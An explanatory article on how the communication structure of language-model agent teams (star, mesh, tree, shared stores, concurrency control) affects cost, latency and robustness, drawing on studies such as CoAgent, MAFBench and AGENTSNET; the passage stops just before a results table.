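# Organisational topology in teams of language-model agents: how the structure of communication affects scale, robustness and speed

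## What is the organisational topology of a team of language-model agents?

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that exchange text while working on one task. Its organisational topology is the pattern of which agents may write to which others. Researchers draw this pattern as a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow, or directed edge, from each agent to any agent it may write to. In one common arrangement, a single agent divides up the work and the others report to it. In another, every agent writes to every other and no agent is in charge. The choice affects what a team costs to run, how long it takes and how far one agent's mistake spreads.

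### From chatbot to agent

In its simplest form, a language model is used as a chatbot, which replies to a message and then waits for the next one. The model handles text in tokens, which are chunks of a word or so, and providers generally charge by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once. An agent is a language model running in a loop, with its own instructions and context and a set of tools. A tool is a function that ordinary software carries out when the model requests it, such as searching the web or running code.

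On each pass through the loop, the model reads the history of the job so far and picks an action, usually a tool call. The environment returns a result, and the software adds both to the history before the model runs again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this as α = π(h), o = E(α), h′ = h ⊕ (α, o), where h is the history, π the decision rule, α the action, E the environment, o the observation it returns, and ⊕ means appending to the history. In their example, the agent searches for "pandas", gets back "Found 5 files", and uses that result to choose its next call. Once the history outgrows the context window, the software truncates it, so an agent on a long job loses part of its record.

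Agents working on the same job need to exchange messages. A message is text that one agent sends to another, and it takes up space in the recipient's context window. Many teams have an orchestrator, which is an agent that divides the task among other agents, called workers. The workers carry out their parts, and the orchestrator combines the results.

### Why use more than one agent

One reason to use several agents is that each has a limited context window. If a job means reading forty company reports, five agents can read eight each and pass on a page of notes, so none of them has to hold all forty. They can also read at the same time, and a second agent can check the first one's work. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, a survey by Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), lists similar benefits, along with the option of giving each agent specialised instructions.

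Dividing work among agents has drawbacks. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps every step in one history, whereas a team has to compress its findings into messages, which loses information. They call this loss a "coordination tax". Parallel work saves time only where the parts do not depend on each other. Checking is probably less useful when the checker is a copy of the model that did the work, with the same blind spots. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that in some studies the improvement came mainly from using models from different families.

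### The formal picture

Kim and colleagues define an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents and E is the environment they share, such as a website, a code repository or a simulated game. C is the communication topology, a list of edges. Ω is the orchestration policy, which covers most of what the edges don't specify: how the team combines its members' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

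Two teams with the same C can behave differently because of Ω. In the independent teams that Kim and colleagues tested, the agents send their outputs to an aggregator and never to each other. The aggregator joins the outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, because the experimenters wanted to separate the effect of parallel work from that of error correction. Adding a majority vote at the end would make this a different system, even though its edges would be the same.

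A round is one cycle in which agents read messages, act and send replies. Under the definition in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each agent at round t reads the original prompt and the responses that its in-neighbours (the agents with an edge pointing to it) produced at round t − 1, then writes a new response. Information can therefore move at most one hop per round. The diameter of the graph, which is the number of hops on the shortest route between the two agents farthest apart, is the smallest number of rounds after which every agent could have received something from every other.

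### The common structures

The table gives a small case of each structure. A channel here is a two-way link, equal to two directed edges.

| Structure | Small case | Channels | Diameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | Five agents in a line | 4 | 4 |
| Star (centralised) | One orchestrator, four workers | 4 | 2 |
| Tree (hierarchical) | One top orchestrator, two below it, two workers under each | 6 | 4 |
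| Full mesh (peer-to-peer) | Five agents, all linked | 10 | 1 |
| Sparse graph (peer-to-peer) | Five agents in a ring | 5 | 2 |
| Independent group | Five agents and a final combining step | 0 between agents | No route exists |
| Hybrid | The star above, with the workers also linked in two pairs | 6 | 2 |
| Shared message pool | Five agents that all post to and read from one board | 5, each to the board | 1, if a post counts as a message to every reader |

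In a chain, each agent continues the previous agent's work; for example, one drafts, the next edits and a third checks facts. Yang and colleagues match chains to step-by-step refinement. Many chains run in only one direction, so the last agent cannot send a problem back to the first and, strictly speaking, the diameter is infinite.

The star has as many channels as the chain but half the diameter, because all messages go through the orchestrator. The orchestrator's context window therefore has to hold what all the workers report. A tree spreads that load over several orchestrators but adds hops. In the seven-agent case, a worker on one side is four hops from a worker on the other. The full mesh connects every pair of agents directly, but each agent has to read messages from four others.

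Sparse graphs fall between the chain and the mesh, and the ring is the easiest to picture. It has the same diameter as the star, but if any member drops out, the remaining four still form a chain. If the star loses its hub, no worker can reach another. The hybrid in the table does only slightly better when it loses its hub, since it splits into two pairs.

A message pool is a common board that agents post to and read from instead of sending messages to specific recipients. Tillmann defines an edge as one agent's output being visible to another, so a pool that every agent reads is a full mesh. If each agent subscribes only to certain kinds of post, the graph is sparser. A topology can also change during a job. Tillmann describes one design in which an agent leaves the conversation as soon as it has given the same answer twice.

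### Messages, instructions and access to the world

A team of language-model agents can be described by three graphs, which may differ from one another. The message graph shows who may write to whom, the authority graph shows who may instruct whom, and the access graph shows who may read or change the world state. The world state is the set of facts the team acts on, such as files, stock levels or a map. A diagram of a team usually shows only one of these graphs, but readers tend to assume it describes all three.

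The difference between message flow and authority is clearest in a hierarchy. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes data flowing up the tree and control flowing down. Hierarchies can also differ in where decisions are made, even though their message graphs could look the same. The survey draws on Fox, a researcher on distributed computing, to distinguish simple, uniform and multi-divisional hierarchies. In a simple hierarchy, one agent at the top decides. In a uniform hierarchy, an agent decides whenever it has both the information and the authority, and each level passes upward only what it must. In a multi-divisional hierarchy, each branch has complete control of its own product, and the top only evaluates and advises.

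Agents can affect one another through the world state without exchanging messages. Suppose four workers report to one orchestrator and all of them can edit the same folder of code. The message graph is a star, but a worker that overwrites a file changes what every other worker will find there without sending a message through the hub. Overlooking the access graph can also waste effort. Kim and colleagues describe a centralised team in a Minecraft crafting task that used one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The inventory check was redundant because every agent could already see the inventory.

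Authority over state is the power to decide which version of the world counts when versions differ. Who can message whom and who has access to what don't determine who holds this authority. For example, two agents may both have permission to write to a file without any rule about whose edit stands.

### Words that change meaning between papers

"Hierarchical" is the term used least consistently. In the table, it means only a tree with orchestrators at several levels. Kim and colleagues use it for the policy of their centralised team, which is a star with one orchestrator. Horling and Lesser would accept that use, since their simplest hierarchy has two levels. Tillmann calls a team hierarchical if some agent has special power, such as a judge that picks the winning answer. By that definition, five agents in a full mesh would be hierarchical if one of them were a judge, even though a full mesh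 is not a tree.

The term "decentralised" is not much clearer. Kim and colleagues use it to mean that all agents write to all others and settle on an answer by consensus, which excludes rings and other sparse graphs. Yang and colleagues suggest trees for "decentralized exploration" but, in the same paper, also associate them with "hierarchical planning". Both can be right if the branches explore separately and planning happens at the top, but then a reader can't tell the structure from the terms. A result about "decentralised teams" is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which agents write to which and how the team decides.

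### Older work on people and computers

Researchers first studied communication graphs in groups of people. In the late 1940s Alex Bavelas, at MIT, described groups as cells joined by links and defined the distance between cells and the centrality of each. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, then tested four patterns on a hundred MIT undergraduates in groups of five: a ring (the "circle"), a chain, a Y and a star (the "wheel"). Each student held a card with five of six symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol on all five cards. Partitions separated the students, who could pass notes only through slots that the experimenter had left open. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved fifteen problems.

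The wheel groups soon settled into sending everything to the central member, who worked out the answer and sent it back. In its best trial, every wheel group needed eight messages, the theoretical minimum, while the ring groups averaged 19.6 in theirs. The ring groups also made more errors, 16.6 per group against 9.8 for the wheel, but they corrected 61% of them, a larger share than any other pattern. Much of the wheel's error total came from one group, whose central member mistook incoming information for finished answers and passed it on to everyone as answers, an early record of a failing orchestrator. The wheel's fastest trials averaged 32 seconds and the ring's 50, but Leavitt wrote that the experiment had not really tested speed, because participants spent most of each trial writing and passing cards.

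Leavitt also distinguished the channels a group has from how it uses them. A five-person chain, for example, can send all its information to the middle member for a decision, or to a member at one end. This distinction applies directly to software, but Leavitt's explanation for the results may not. He attributed many of the differences to how much independence each position gave its occupant, and ring members did enjoy their jobs more.

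By the 1980s, researchers were treating firms and computer networks as versions of the same problem. Fox (1981) viewed distributed computer systems as organisations. Malone and Smith (1984), in *Tradeoffs in Designing Organizations*, applied a single model to the history of American business and to task scheduling in networks. Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects*, defined an organisation by its goals, tasks, actors, messages and method of assigning tasks. Malone compared structures on production cost (capacity and delay), coordination cost (links and messages) and vulnerability cost (the expected loss when an actor fails).

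Malone's running example is General Motors. If each car division has its own factory, a breakdown stops only that division. If the divisions share a pool of factories, a manager can move work away from a broken one, but the failure of that manager disrupts every product. As the organisation grows, the ranking of structures on any one cost stays the same in Malone's model, but the costs rise at different rates. Coordination cost rises fastest where every buyer deals directly with every seller, so the best structure overall can change with size alone. Malone called the model a kind of "frictionless plane", and its assumption that somebody notices when a factory breaks matters a good deal for language models, because a confident wrong answer gives no sign that an agent has failed.

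Horling and Lesser's survey covered two decades of such work on software agents and nine kinds of organisation, from hierarchies to markets. They report general agreement that no one type suits every situation. Flat hierarchies can overload the agents at the top, and tall ones add delay. They also note that a failed top agent is easy to replace, but the information it had accumulated may be hard to restore.

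### What to measure

Scalability is how a team's results change as agents are added to the same kind of task. Experimenters measure it by varying the number of agents, n, and recording the success rate and resources used at each size. They also need to state the budget, because a larger team has more total computation if each new agent brings its own allowance of tokens, but less per agent if the total is fixed. Kim and colleagues fixed the total by giving teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps. They measure coordination overhead as (T_team − T_single) / T_single, where T is the number of turns, so a team that takes 30 turns on a job that one agent finishes in 10 has an overhead of 200%.

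Robustness is the share of its normal performance that a team keeps when something goes wrong. The direct test is to introduce a fault (a crash, a false message, a saboteur) and compare success rates with and without it. A team that solves 80 tasks in 100 when healthy and 60 with one faulty member has a robustness of 75%. Kim and colleagues measure something different, which they call error amplification. Their task-level figure is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, with no fault introduced, and is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. A second figure, which they estimate from the tokens in the execution logs, ranges from about 4 to 17, but this does not mean that teams fail 4 to 17 times as often.

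Latency is the time from the start of the task to the final answer. It depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must finish one after another, whereas token use is the sum over all agents. Suppose five workers each take ten minutes and use 100,000 tokens, and an orchestrator then takes two minutes and uses 20,000 tokens to combine their results. The job takes 12 minutes if the workers run in parallel and 52 minutes if they run one after another, but it uses 520,000 tokens either way. If one worker is a straggler and takes half an hour, the parallel team takes 32 minutes, however quickly the other four finish.

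The same split appears in the formulas of Kim and colleagues. A star with n workers, r rounds and up to k steps per worker in each round makes on the order of r × n × k model calls. They give its sequential depth as r, which counts rounds. In model calls, the longest sequence is closer to r × k plus the orchestrator's own turns, and this is the number to compare with a single agent's k steps. Faster teams often send more messages, too. Leavitt calculated that five people in a ring could solve the symbol problem in three time units only by sending fourteen messages, and would need longer if they sent the minimum of eight.

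## Who holds the authoritative record of the task and its environment?

An agent works from the text it last read into its context window, and that text does not update when the environment changes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a stale view, which the agent keeps using until it reads again or receives a message about the change. Five agents can hold five versions of one file, each correct when it was read, so a team needs a way to determine which version is authoritative.

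### Where authority can sit

| Authority sits with | Who can write | Who sees a change, and when | What settles a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The orchestrator's context | The orchestrator, from workers' reports | Workers, when the orchestrator next writes to them | The orchestrator's judgement |
| One designated writer | That agent or program; the others send requests | Anyone who reads the record after the write | The order in which the writer takes requests |
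| A shared store (repository, database, blackboard) | Every agent with permission | Agents that read again or subscribe to updates | The store's rule: last write wins, a lock, a version check or a merge |
| An environment program or "game master" | Only the program; agents propose actions | Agents, in their next observation | Fixed rules, or a model's judgement |
| Nowhere | Each agent, in its own context | Agents that receive a message about it | Discussion, a vote, or nothing |

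Keeping the record in the orchestrator's context needs no extra software, and it suits a star topology, where every report already goes through the hub. But the record then contains only what workers have reported. If one worker reports that all tests pass and another then breaks one, the record stays wrong until someone runs the tests again. A designated writer avoids conflicting writes by taking requests one at a time. The writer can be an agent or a short ordinary program, which handles a request in milliseconds where a language model needs seconds.

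Shared stores range from databases with strict rules to blackboards. A blackboard is a message pool that collects hypotheses, constraints and partial results for others to build on; *ARIADNE* (2026) uses one for competitive programming. Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, traces the idea to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system described in 1980. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) goes further, giving agents no private memory and no way to communicate except through the board. Settling a conflict there depends on a language model noticing it. A conflict-resolver agent looks for contradictions among the posts and names the agents involved, who then discuss the matter and post again.

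Two surveys list drawbacks of such boards. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) mentions clutter, competing writes and a lack of permissions by role, and *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) adds bottlenecks and false or malicious posts. A board can also be out of date. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in Minecraft acting on a message that was accurate when it was written, even though another agent has since changed the situation.

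Without an authoritative record, agents can act on a plan that has already been corrected. In another case from Yang, Li and colleagues, one agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. If the team had kept the plan in one place and required agents to check it before acting, the third agent could have seen the correction.

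### When the environment is in charge

In a simulation or game, agents usually can't change the world themselves. They propose actions, and a program works out what happens. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, compare this arrangement with others in a test suite called MAFBench. They sort general-purpose frameworks, the software kits for building agent teams, by who controls the flow of work:

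- **The developer.** In LangGraph, the developer draws a graph in advance, and work moves along its edges.
- **The agents.** In CrewAI, agents with written roles delegate to one another while the job is running.
- **The environment.** In Concordia, a library for social simulation, agents act on a shared world and a game master resolves each action.

Control of the flow is related to authority over state but distinct from it. Only the third group keeps an explicit world state from round to round. Orogat and colleagues note that a team in either of the other two has to reconstruct its shared state from message history.

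The researchers tested one system of each kind on the same small job, planning a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. All of the systems ran GPT-4o mini. LangGraph used four model calls and 138 input tokens. CrewAI used seven calls and 2,677 input tokens, partly because each specialist agent needed a second call to read its tool's result. The researchers wrote a minimal program, which they call a skeleton, for the environment-led version. It also made four calls, but it used 296 input tokens, more than LangGraph, because every observation included the state of the environment.

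In a separate test, Orogat and colleagues asked each framework "What is 2+2?" fifty times. A direct call to the model had a median time of 495 milliseconds, and Concordia took 30.6 seconds, about sixty times as long. The researchers included the skeleton to explain this difference. It has the same structure as Concordia, with an environment between agents and their actions, but took only 522 milliseconds (it completed 46 of its 50 runs). They therefore attribute the delay to Concordia's implementation rather than its structure.

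They also measured the time spent outside model calls, which was 13.7 milliseconds in the skeleton and 28.6 seconds in Concordia, or 91.5% of Concordia's total. The coding agent OpenHands sent a prompt of nearly the same length and spent only 12 milliseconds outside the model, so prompt length does not explain the delay. The researchers attribute it to the game master, which uses the model to narrate and resolve actions, and to persistent loops and the saving of state. But model calls took less than a tenth of Concordia's time, so the surrounding code probably accounts for most of the delay.

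The test shows that putting the environment in charge can add little overhead, but only on a narrow task. A sum with one answer involves no shared state and no conflict. The skeleton also applies actions with fixed code, which works when a developer can list the legal actions in advance, such as "reserve 6 units". An action like "persuade the supplier to deliver early" needs something to judge its outcome, and if a language model does the judging, each judgement adds the time and cost of a model call.

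### Connection and visibility

Orogat and colleagues also point out that a shared environment separates connection from visibility, which affects how to read any study of topology. When agents can only send messages, each one sees only what its neighbours send, so connection and visibility are the same. Five workers linked only to a central environment form a star, which is a sparse graph, yet all five may be able to see the whole state. A fact that would take two hops by message is available to each worker at its next read.

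The coordination runs in MAFBench allowed no shared store, because a state that every agent could read would have made every structure equally dense. The researchers left teams with shared environments to future work. Results from message-only experiments may therefore overstate how much a sparse graph hinders a team that shares a repository. Shared state also has drawbacks, since an agent has to choose to look at it, and whatever the agent reads takes up space in its context window.

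A shared store can also give every agent the wrong information. Orogat and colleagues found that the built-in memories they tested had no native way to revise or remove a fact, so old versions remained alongside new ones. They tested five memory designs, two at several context sizes, with questions about facts that later text had changed. The best average score was 20.2 out of 100. On questions that required combining several facts, every design scored below 5.

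### Two agents and ten units of stock

Suppose two agents each read "10 units in stock" and each decides to reserve 6 for its own customer. The stock can't cover both reservations, so the outcome depends on how the team handles the two writes.

| Method | Stock recorded at the end | Units promised | The second agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control, each writes the new total | 4 | 12 | Reports success |
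| No control, each subtracts 6 | −2 | 12 | Reports success |
| Lock | 4 | 6 | Waits, then reads 4 |
| Version check at write time | 4 | 6 | Gets an error and has to read again |
| Merge of two edited copies, as text | 4 | 12 | Reports success |
| Merge that adds up the subtractions | −2 | 12 | Reports success |
| Single writer | 4 | 6 | Gets a refusal |

Without concurrency control, the form of the write affects whether the error is visible. If two agents each calculate 10 − 6 and write 4, the second write replaces the first with the same number, and nothing in the record looks wrong. Database researchers call this a lost update. If each agent instead tells the store to subtract 6, the stock falls to −2, which at least reveals the problem. Lost updates also occur in real software. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in deer-flow, an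 agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of the record, and it has to cover the read as well as the write. The first agent takes the lock, reads 10, decides, writes 4 and releases the lock. The second agent then reads 4, which shows that it can't have 6. If both agents instead take shared locks to read and then request exclusive locks to write, they deadlock, each waiting indefinitely for the other.

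With a version check, the store keeps a version number with the stock level. Both agents read "10, version 17". The first writes "4, if the version is still 17", and the store accepts the write and moves to version 18. The second agent's write then fails. Neither agent has to wait, but the second agent's planning is wasted.

Suppose two agents each try to reserve 6 of the 10 units in stock. In a merge, each agent edits its own copy of the record and software combines the copies afterwards. Both copies change from 10 to 4, so a text-based tool such as Git detects no conflict and keeps 4. A merge that applies both subtractions gives −2. Neither method determines which customer loses out, so someone has to add a rule for that. With a single writer, both agents send the request "reserve 6", and the writer grants the first to arrive and refuses the other. The refused agent may still need to change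 a plan it based on 10 units.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes three checks a system can make at write time. It can reject a write if anything in the store has changed, if anything the agent read has changed, or if the condition for the action no longer holds. Suppose each agent wants only 3 units, and 7 remain after the first reservation. A version check still stops the second agent because the number it read has changed, but a check for "at least 3 in stock" lets it through. Checking the condition wastes the least work, provided that somebody has stated the right one. If the price had also risen above the customer's budget, a check on stock alone would still approve the order.

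### Why agents strain the usual methods

Yang, Li and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor coordination among agents are really failures of concurrency control, the methods that keep simultaneous reads and writes from corrupting shared data. Databases have used locks and version checks for decades, but Yang, Li and colleagues argue against simply copying them, mainly because of timing. A tool call typically takes milliseconds, but the model may think for seconds or minutes between reading and writing. An agent that holds a lock while it thinks makes everyone else wait, and one that takes no lock may have its write rejected after minutes of thinking.

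Several design choices reduce the damage. Locking single functions instead of whole files lets two agents work on different parts of a file at the same time, but requires more bookkeeping. An error that explains what changed is more useful to an agent than "please retry", as long as the model can use the explanation. Giving each agent a consistent snapshot ensures that reading never blocks writing. But both stock agents could read 10 from a snapshot, and Khan shows formally that snapshots alone don't prevent stale writes. The system must also check, when an agent writes, that what the agent read is still true.

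Some conflicts occur even when no two agents write to the same thing. Lyu and colleagues recorded one on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines running many small services. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty software image and restore the right one. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later take a little live traffic, using the same image as the original. A listed the faulty services before the canary existed. B read the faulty image at 4.5 seconds and created the canary at 6.1. A repaired the services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image.

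If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the correct image. Serialisability, the usual standard for concurrency control, requires the result to match what the agents would have produced by working one after another in some order. Giving each agent its own files to edit would not have helped, because A and B already wrote to different objects. The agents could not have worked on separate copies either, because the cluster was a single live system.

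Lyu and colleagues' remedy, CoAgent, relies on the agents' ability to judge a change. The software ranks the agents at the start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the lower-ranked agent gets a notice, decides whether the change affects its plan, and repairs only the affected steps. Notices go only from higher-ranked to lower-ranked agents, because otherwise two agents could keep overturning each other's work forever. Each tool saves what it needs to undo its own writes. An action that can't be undone, such as a payment, waits until all the higher-ranked agents have finished.

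They compared five methods on ten pairs of tasks, running each method ten times on each pair. The table gives the average speed relative to running the agents one after another, and the result for the canary.

| Method | Average speed, ten pairs | Canary case | Canary's image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 1.0× | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No control | About 1.5× | 31.8 s | Faulty |
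| Locks | 1.04× | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Check, then abort and restart | 0.93× | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 s | Correct |

Without concurrency control, only 13% of trials ended in a valid state. Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, mostly because agents read widely at the start and then blocked one another when they tried to write. Restarting agents used 1.83 times as many tokens as running them one at a time, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. CoAgent's success rate was about 5% below that of running agents one at a time, and in five of the hundred trials an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

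These results come from pairs of agents running a low-cost model, DeepSeek v4 flash, on tasks chosen because they conflict. They are weak evidence of how often agents conflict in ordinary work. CoAgent also depends on every tool declaring what it reads and writes, so an agent with unrestricted command-line access could bypass it.

Khan found lower overheads than Lyu and colleagues did. Snapshots with a check at write time added about 8% to token use on one workload, and locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The amount of contention may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Khan's own workloads had stale-write rates of 1%, 35% and 100%, though Khan designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to give such results.

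### Separate copies and automatic merges

Coding teams can often give each agent its own copy of the repository and combine the results later. Yang, Li and colleagues cite results for CAID, a system that does this and checks the work when merging it. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for a team sharing one workspace. In that comparison, adding agents helped only when they had separate copies.

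Pugachev tested a shared document that merges edits continuously using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), whose copies all reach the same content without locks. One agent wrote an outline of a small web application with "TODO" markers, and up to five others each claimed a marker and wrote the missing code. Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 600 runs, the copies converged and no edit needed merging by hand.

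The code can be wrong even when all the copies agree. Agents declared the same thing twice or used types that didn't match. After inspecting 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which are hard to reconcile with that estimate. The parallel runs ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower than the sequential ones, and in the three slower tasks the parallel agents also wrote 82–189% more code. Because both modes used the same shared document, the experiment doesn't show whether a CRDT is better than locks or separate branches.

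The method for claiming a marker could also let two agents begin the same work. An agent writes its name on the marker, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its name is still there. Pugachev proves that only one agent can win, assuming that all copies agree by then. But the paper reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 200 milliseconds, so a rival's claim could arrive after the check. A longer wait would make duplicate work less likely, and a single program handing out the markers would prevent it.

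### Decisions that never reach the record

All these methods protect facts that someone has written down. In 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay, "Don't Build Multi-Agents", about a problem they don't cover. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes its two principles, which are that agents should share full traces of their work and not just individual messages, and that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

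In Yan's example, two agents build a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Their instructions don't specify the art style or how heavy the bird should feel, so each agent makes its own choices. They write to separate files, every version check passes, and the merge is clean, but the parts don't fit. A lock wouldn't prevent this, because neither agent recorded its decisions about style. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a later session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone. According to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, Yan's essay advised keeping the work in one continuous context, although Yan expected teams to become more practical in time.

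An early reply, *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025), pointed out that Cognition's own design was already a multi-agent system because it used a second model to compress a long history. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it exposes a difficulty with the first principle. Full traces eventually outgrow the context window, and then even a single agent depends on a summary that may leave out a decision.

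LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* makes a narrower claim, that the problem lies mostly with writing. Several agents can read at the same time with little risk, but what they write may be incompatible. LangChain's example is Anthropic's research system, where multiple agents gather material in parallel but the report is not written in parallel. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* also recommends starting with one agent, and describes teams that divided planning, execution and review among agents and lost context at each handoff.

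The strongest disagreement came from Cosine, which sells multi-agent coding tools. Its *You Should Build Multi-Agents* calls the Flappy Bird case a straw man and compares dismissing agent teams to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison partly supports the other side, because software for multi-core processors needed careful control of shared memory. A good orchestrator could specify the art style before splitting the work, but anticipating every such choice in a large program would be harder, and that problem remains even if the Flappy Bird case is a straw man.

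About ten months after the essay, Yan revised the advice. Cognition now reports success with a narrower class of teams, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), one agent may write code while another reviews it, or a small, fast model may consult a larger one on hard questions. Cognition also lets Devin delegate parts of a large task to other Devins, each on its own isolated virtual machine. If those agents all produce code, they still write in parallel, but to separate copies, and whoever combines their work has authority over the shared version.

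## What happens to coordination as more agents are added?

Whoever combines the work of several agents has to read it first, and the amount to read grows with the team. The topology determines how fast that amount grows and which agents do the reading.

### How the load grows

Suppose 64 workers each write a 500-token report every round. In a star, the orchestrator reads every report, or 64 × 500 = 32,000 tokens. In a full mesh, each agent reads 63 reports, or 31,500 tokens, and the 64 agents together read about 2 million. In a tree with eight workers to a manager (a lower-level orchestrator), each manager reads 4,000 tokens and writes a 500-token summary. The top orchestrator reads the eight summaries, which also total 4,000 tokens, so no agent reads more than that.

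The table gives the general formulas for n workers, messages of m tokens and b workers or managers under each manager, followed by the values for this case.

| Per round | Star | Full mesh | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels | n = 64 | n(n − 1)/2 = 2,016 | b(n − 1)/(b − 1) = 72 |
| Messages | n = 64 | n(n − 1) = 4,032 | b(n − 1)/(b − 1) = 72 |
| Tokens read by the busiest agent | nm = 32,000 | (n − 1)m = 31,500 | bm = 4,000 |
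| Tokens read by all agents | nm = 32,000 | n(n − 1)m = 2,016,000 | bm(n − 1)/(b − 1) = 36,000 |
| Hops between the furthest two | 2 | 1 | 2 log_b n = 4 |

The star and tree columns count only reports sent up to managers. Replies would double the number of messages but give each manager only one more message to read.

With 512 workers, the orchestrator in a star reads 256,000 tokens a round. Every agent in a full mesh reads almost as much, for a total of about 131 million tokens. A tree can be extended by adding another level of managers, so its busiest agent still reads 4,000.

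The drawback of the tree is the extra summarising. Each manager reduces 4,000 tokens to 500, so the top orchestrator reads an eighth as much text as 64 workers wrote, or a sixty-fourth as much with 512 workers. If a manager leaves out a detail, no agent above it can use that detail without asking for it. Smaller groups reduce how much each manager reads but add levels. With four workers to a manager, no agent reads more than 2,000 tokens, but the 64 workers need 21 managers (including the top one) instead of 9, and the longest route grows from four hops to six.

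The amount an agent has to read also grows over time, because each message stays in the recipient's history. If the orchestrator in a star takes in 32,000 tokens a round, it fills a 128,000-token context window in four rounds, while a manager in the tree has room for 32 rounds. The model rereads the whole history at each call, so over those four rounds the orchestrator processes 32,000 + 64,000 + 96,000 + 128,000 = 320,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents.

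### Local tasks and global tasks

A sparse communication graph limits how much each agent has to read. In a hypercube of 64 agents, for example, each agent has six neighbours and no two agents are more than six hops apart. Each agent then reads only 3,000 tokens a round. Whether such a team can do its job depends on how far information has to travel.

Some tasks are local, meaning that an agent needs to know only what its neighbours are doing. One example is graph colouring, in which agents must sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbours share one. If no agent has more than Δ neighbours and there are Δ + 1 groups, every agent always has a free group to choose, because its neighbours can occupy at most Δ of them. Agents farther away don't restrict its choice.

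Getting all the agents to agree on one value is a global task. Because information moves at most one hop per round, an agent in a ring of 64 can know about at most 20 others after ten rounds. By then, two distant stretches of the ring might have settled on different values without any agent in either stretch knowing about the other.

In distributed-computing theory, the minimum number of rounds needed for agreement grows with the network's diameter D. For colouring, the known lower bound grows with log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, before the result is 1 or less. In base 2, log* n is 4 for any team of 17 to 65,536 agents, so the bound hardly depends on team size.

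Experimenters often allow 2D + 1 rounds for global tasks. This is enough for a message to cross the graph and a reply to return, with one round to spare. The table applies this limit to teams with 500-token messages.

| 64 agents | Diameter | Round limit | Most tokens read by one agent per round | Tokens read by all agents, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 32 | 65 | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
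| Six neighbours each | 6 | 13 | 3,000 | 2.5 million |
| Full mesh | 1 | 3 | 31,500 | 6.0 million |
| Star (64 workers plus a hub that replies) | 2 | 5 | 32,000 | 0.3 million |

The star needs by far the fewest tokens because its hub can choose a value and tell everyone. The ring's total assumes that an agent can fit what it has heard from dozens of others into 500 tokens, which gets harder the further information travels.

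### Five tasks from distributed computing

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, turned this theory into a benchmark for language-model agents. It has five tasks:

- **Colouring.** Each agent picks a group that none of its neighbours is in.
- **Matching.** Agents form pairs with neighbours, and no two neighbours may both be left without a partner.
- **Vertex cover.** The team picks coordinators so that every link has a coordinator at one end or the other, with no more coordinators than necessary.
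- **Leader election.** Exactly one agent declares itself leader.
- **Consensus.** All the agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.

The first three are local and the last two are global. The networks come from three families. Small-world graphs consist mostly of links between near neighbours, with a few shortcuts. Scale-free graphs have a few hubs with many links. Delaunay graphs join points that lie close together on a plane, so a message has to cross the plane in short steps.

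Each agent starts out knowing its own name, its neighbours' names, the size of the team and the number of rounds. In every round, all the agents write at once, and each can send a different message to each neighbour. They read the replies in the next round. The main test used 27 graphs, three from each family at each size (4, 8 and 16 agents). The global tasks ran for 2D + 1 rounds and the local ones for four, five or six, depending on the number of agents. A run counted as solved only if the whole network met the task's conditions.

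The table gives the share of runs solved by six of the ten models, all of which date from mid-2025 or earlier.

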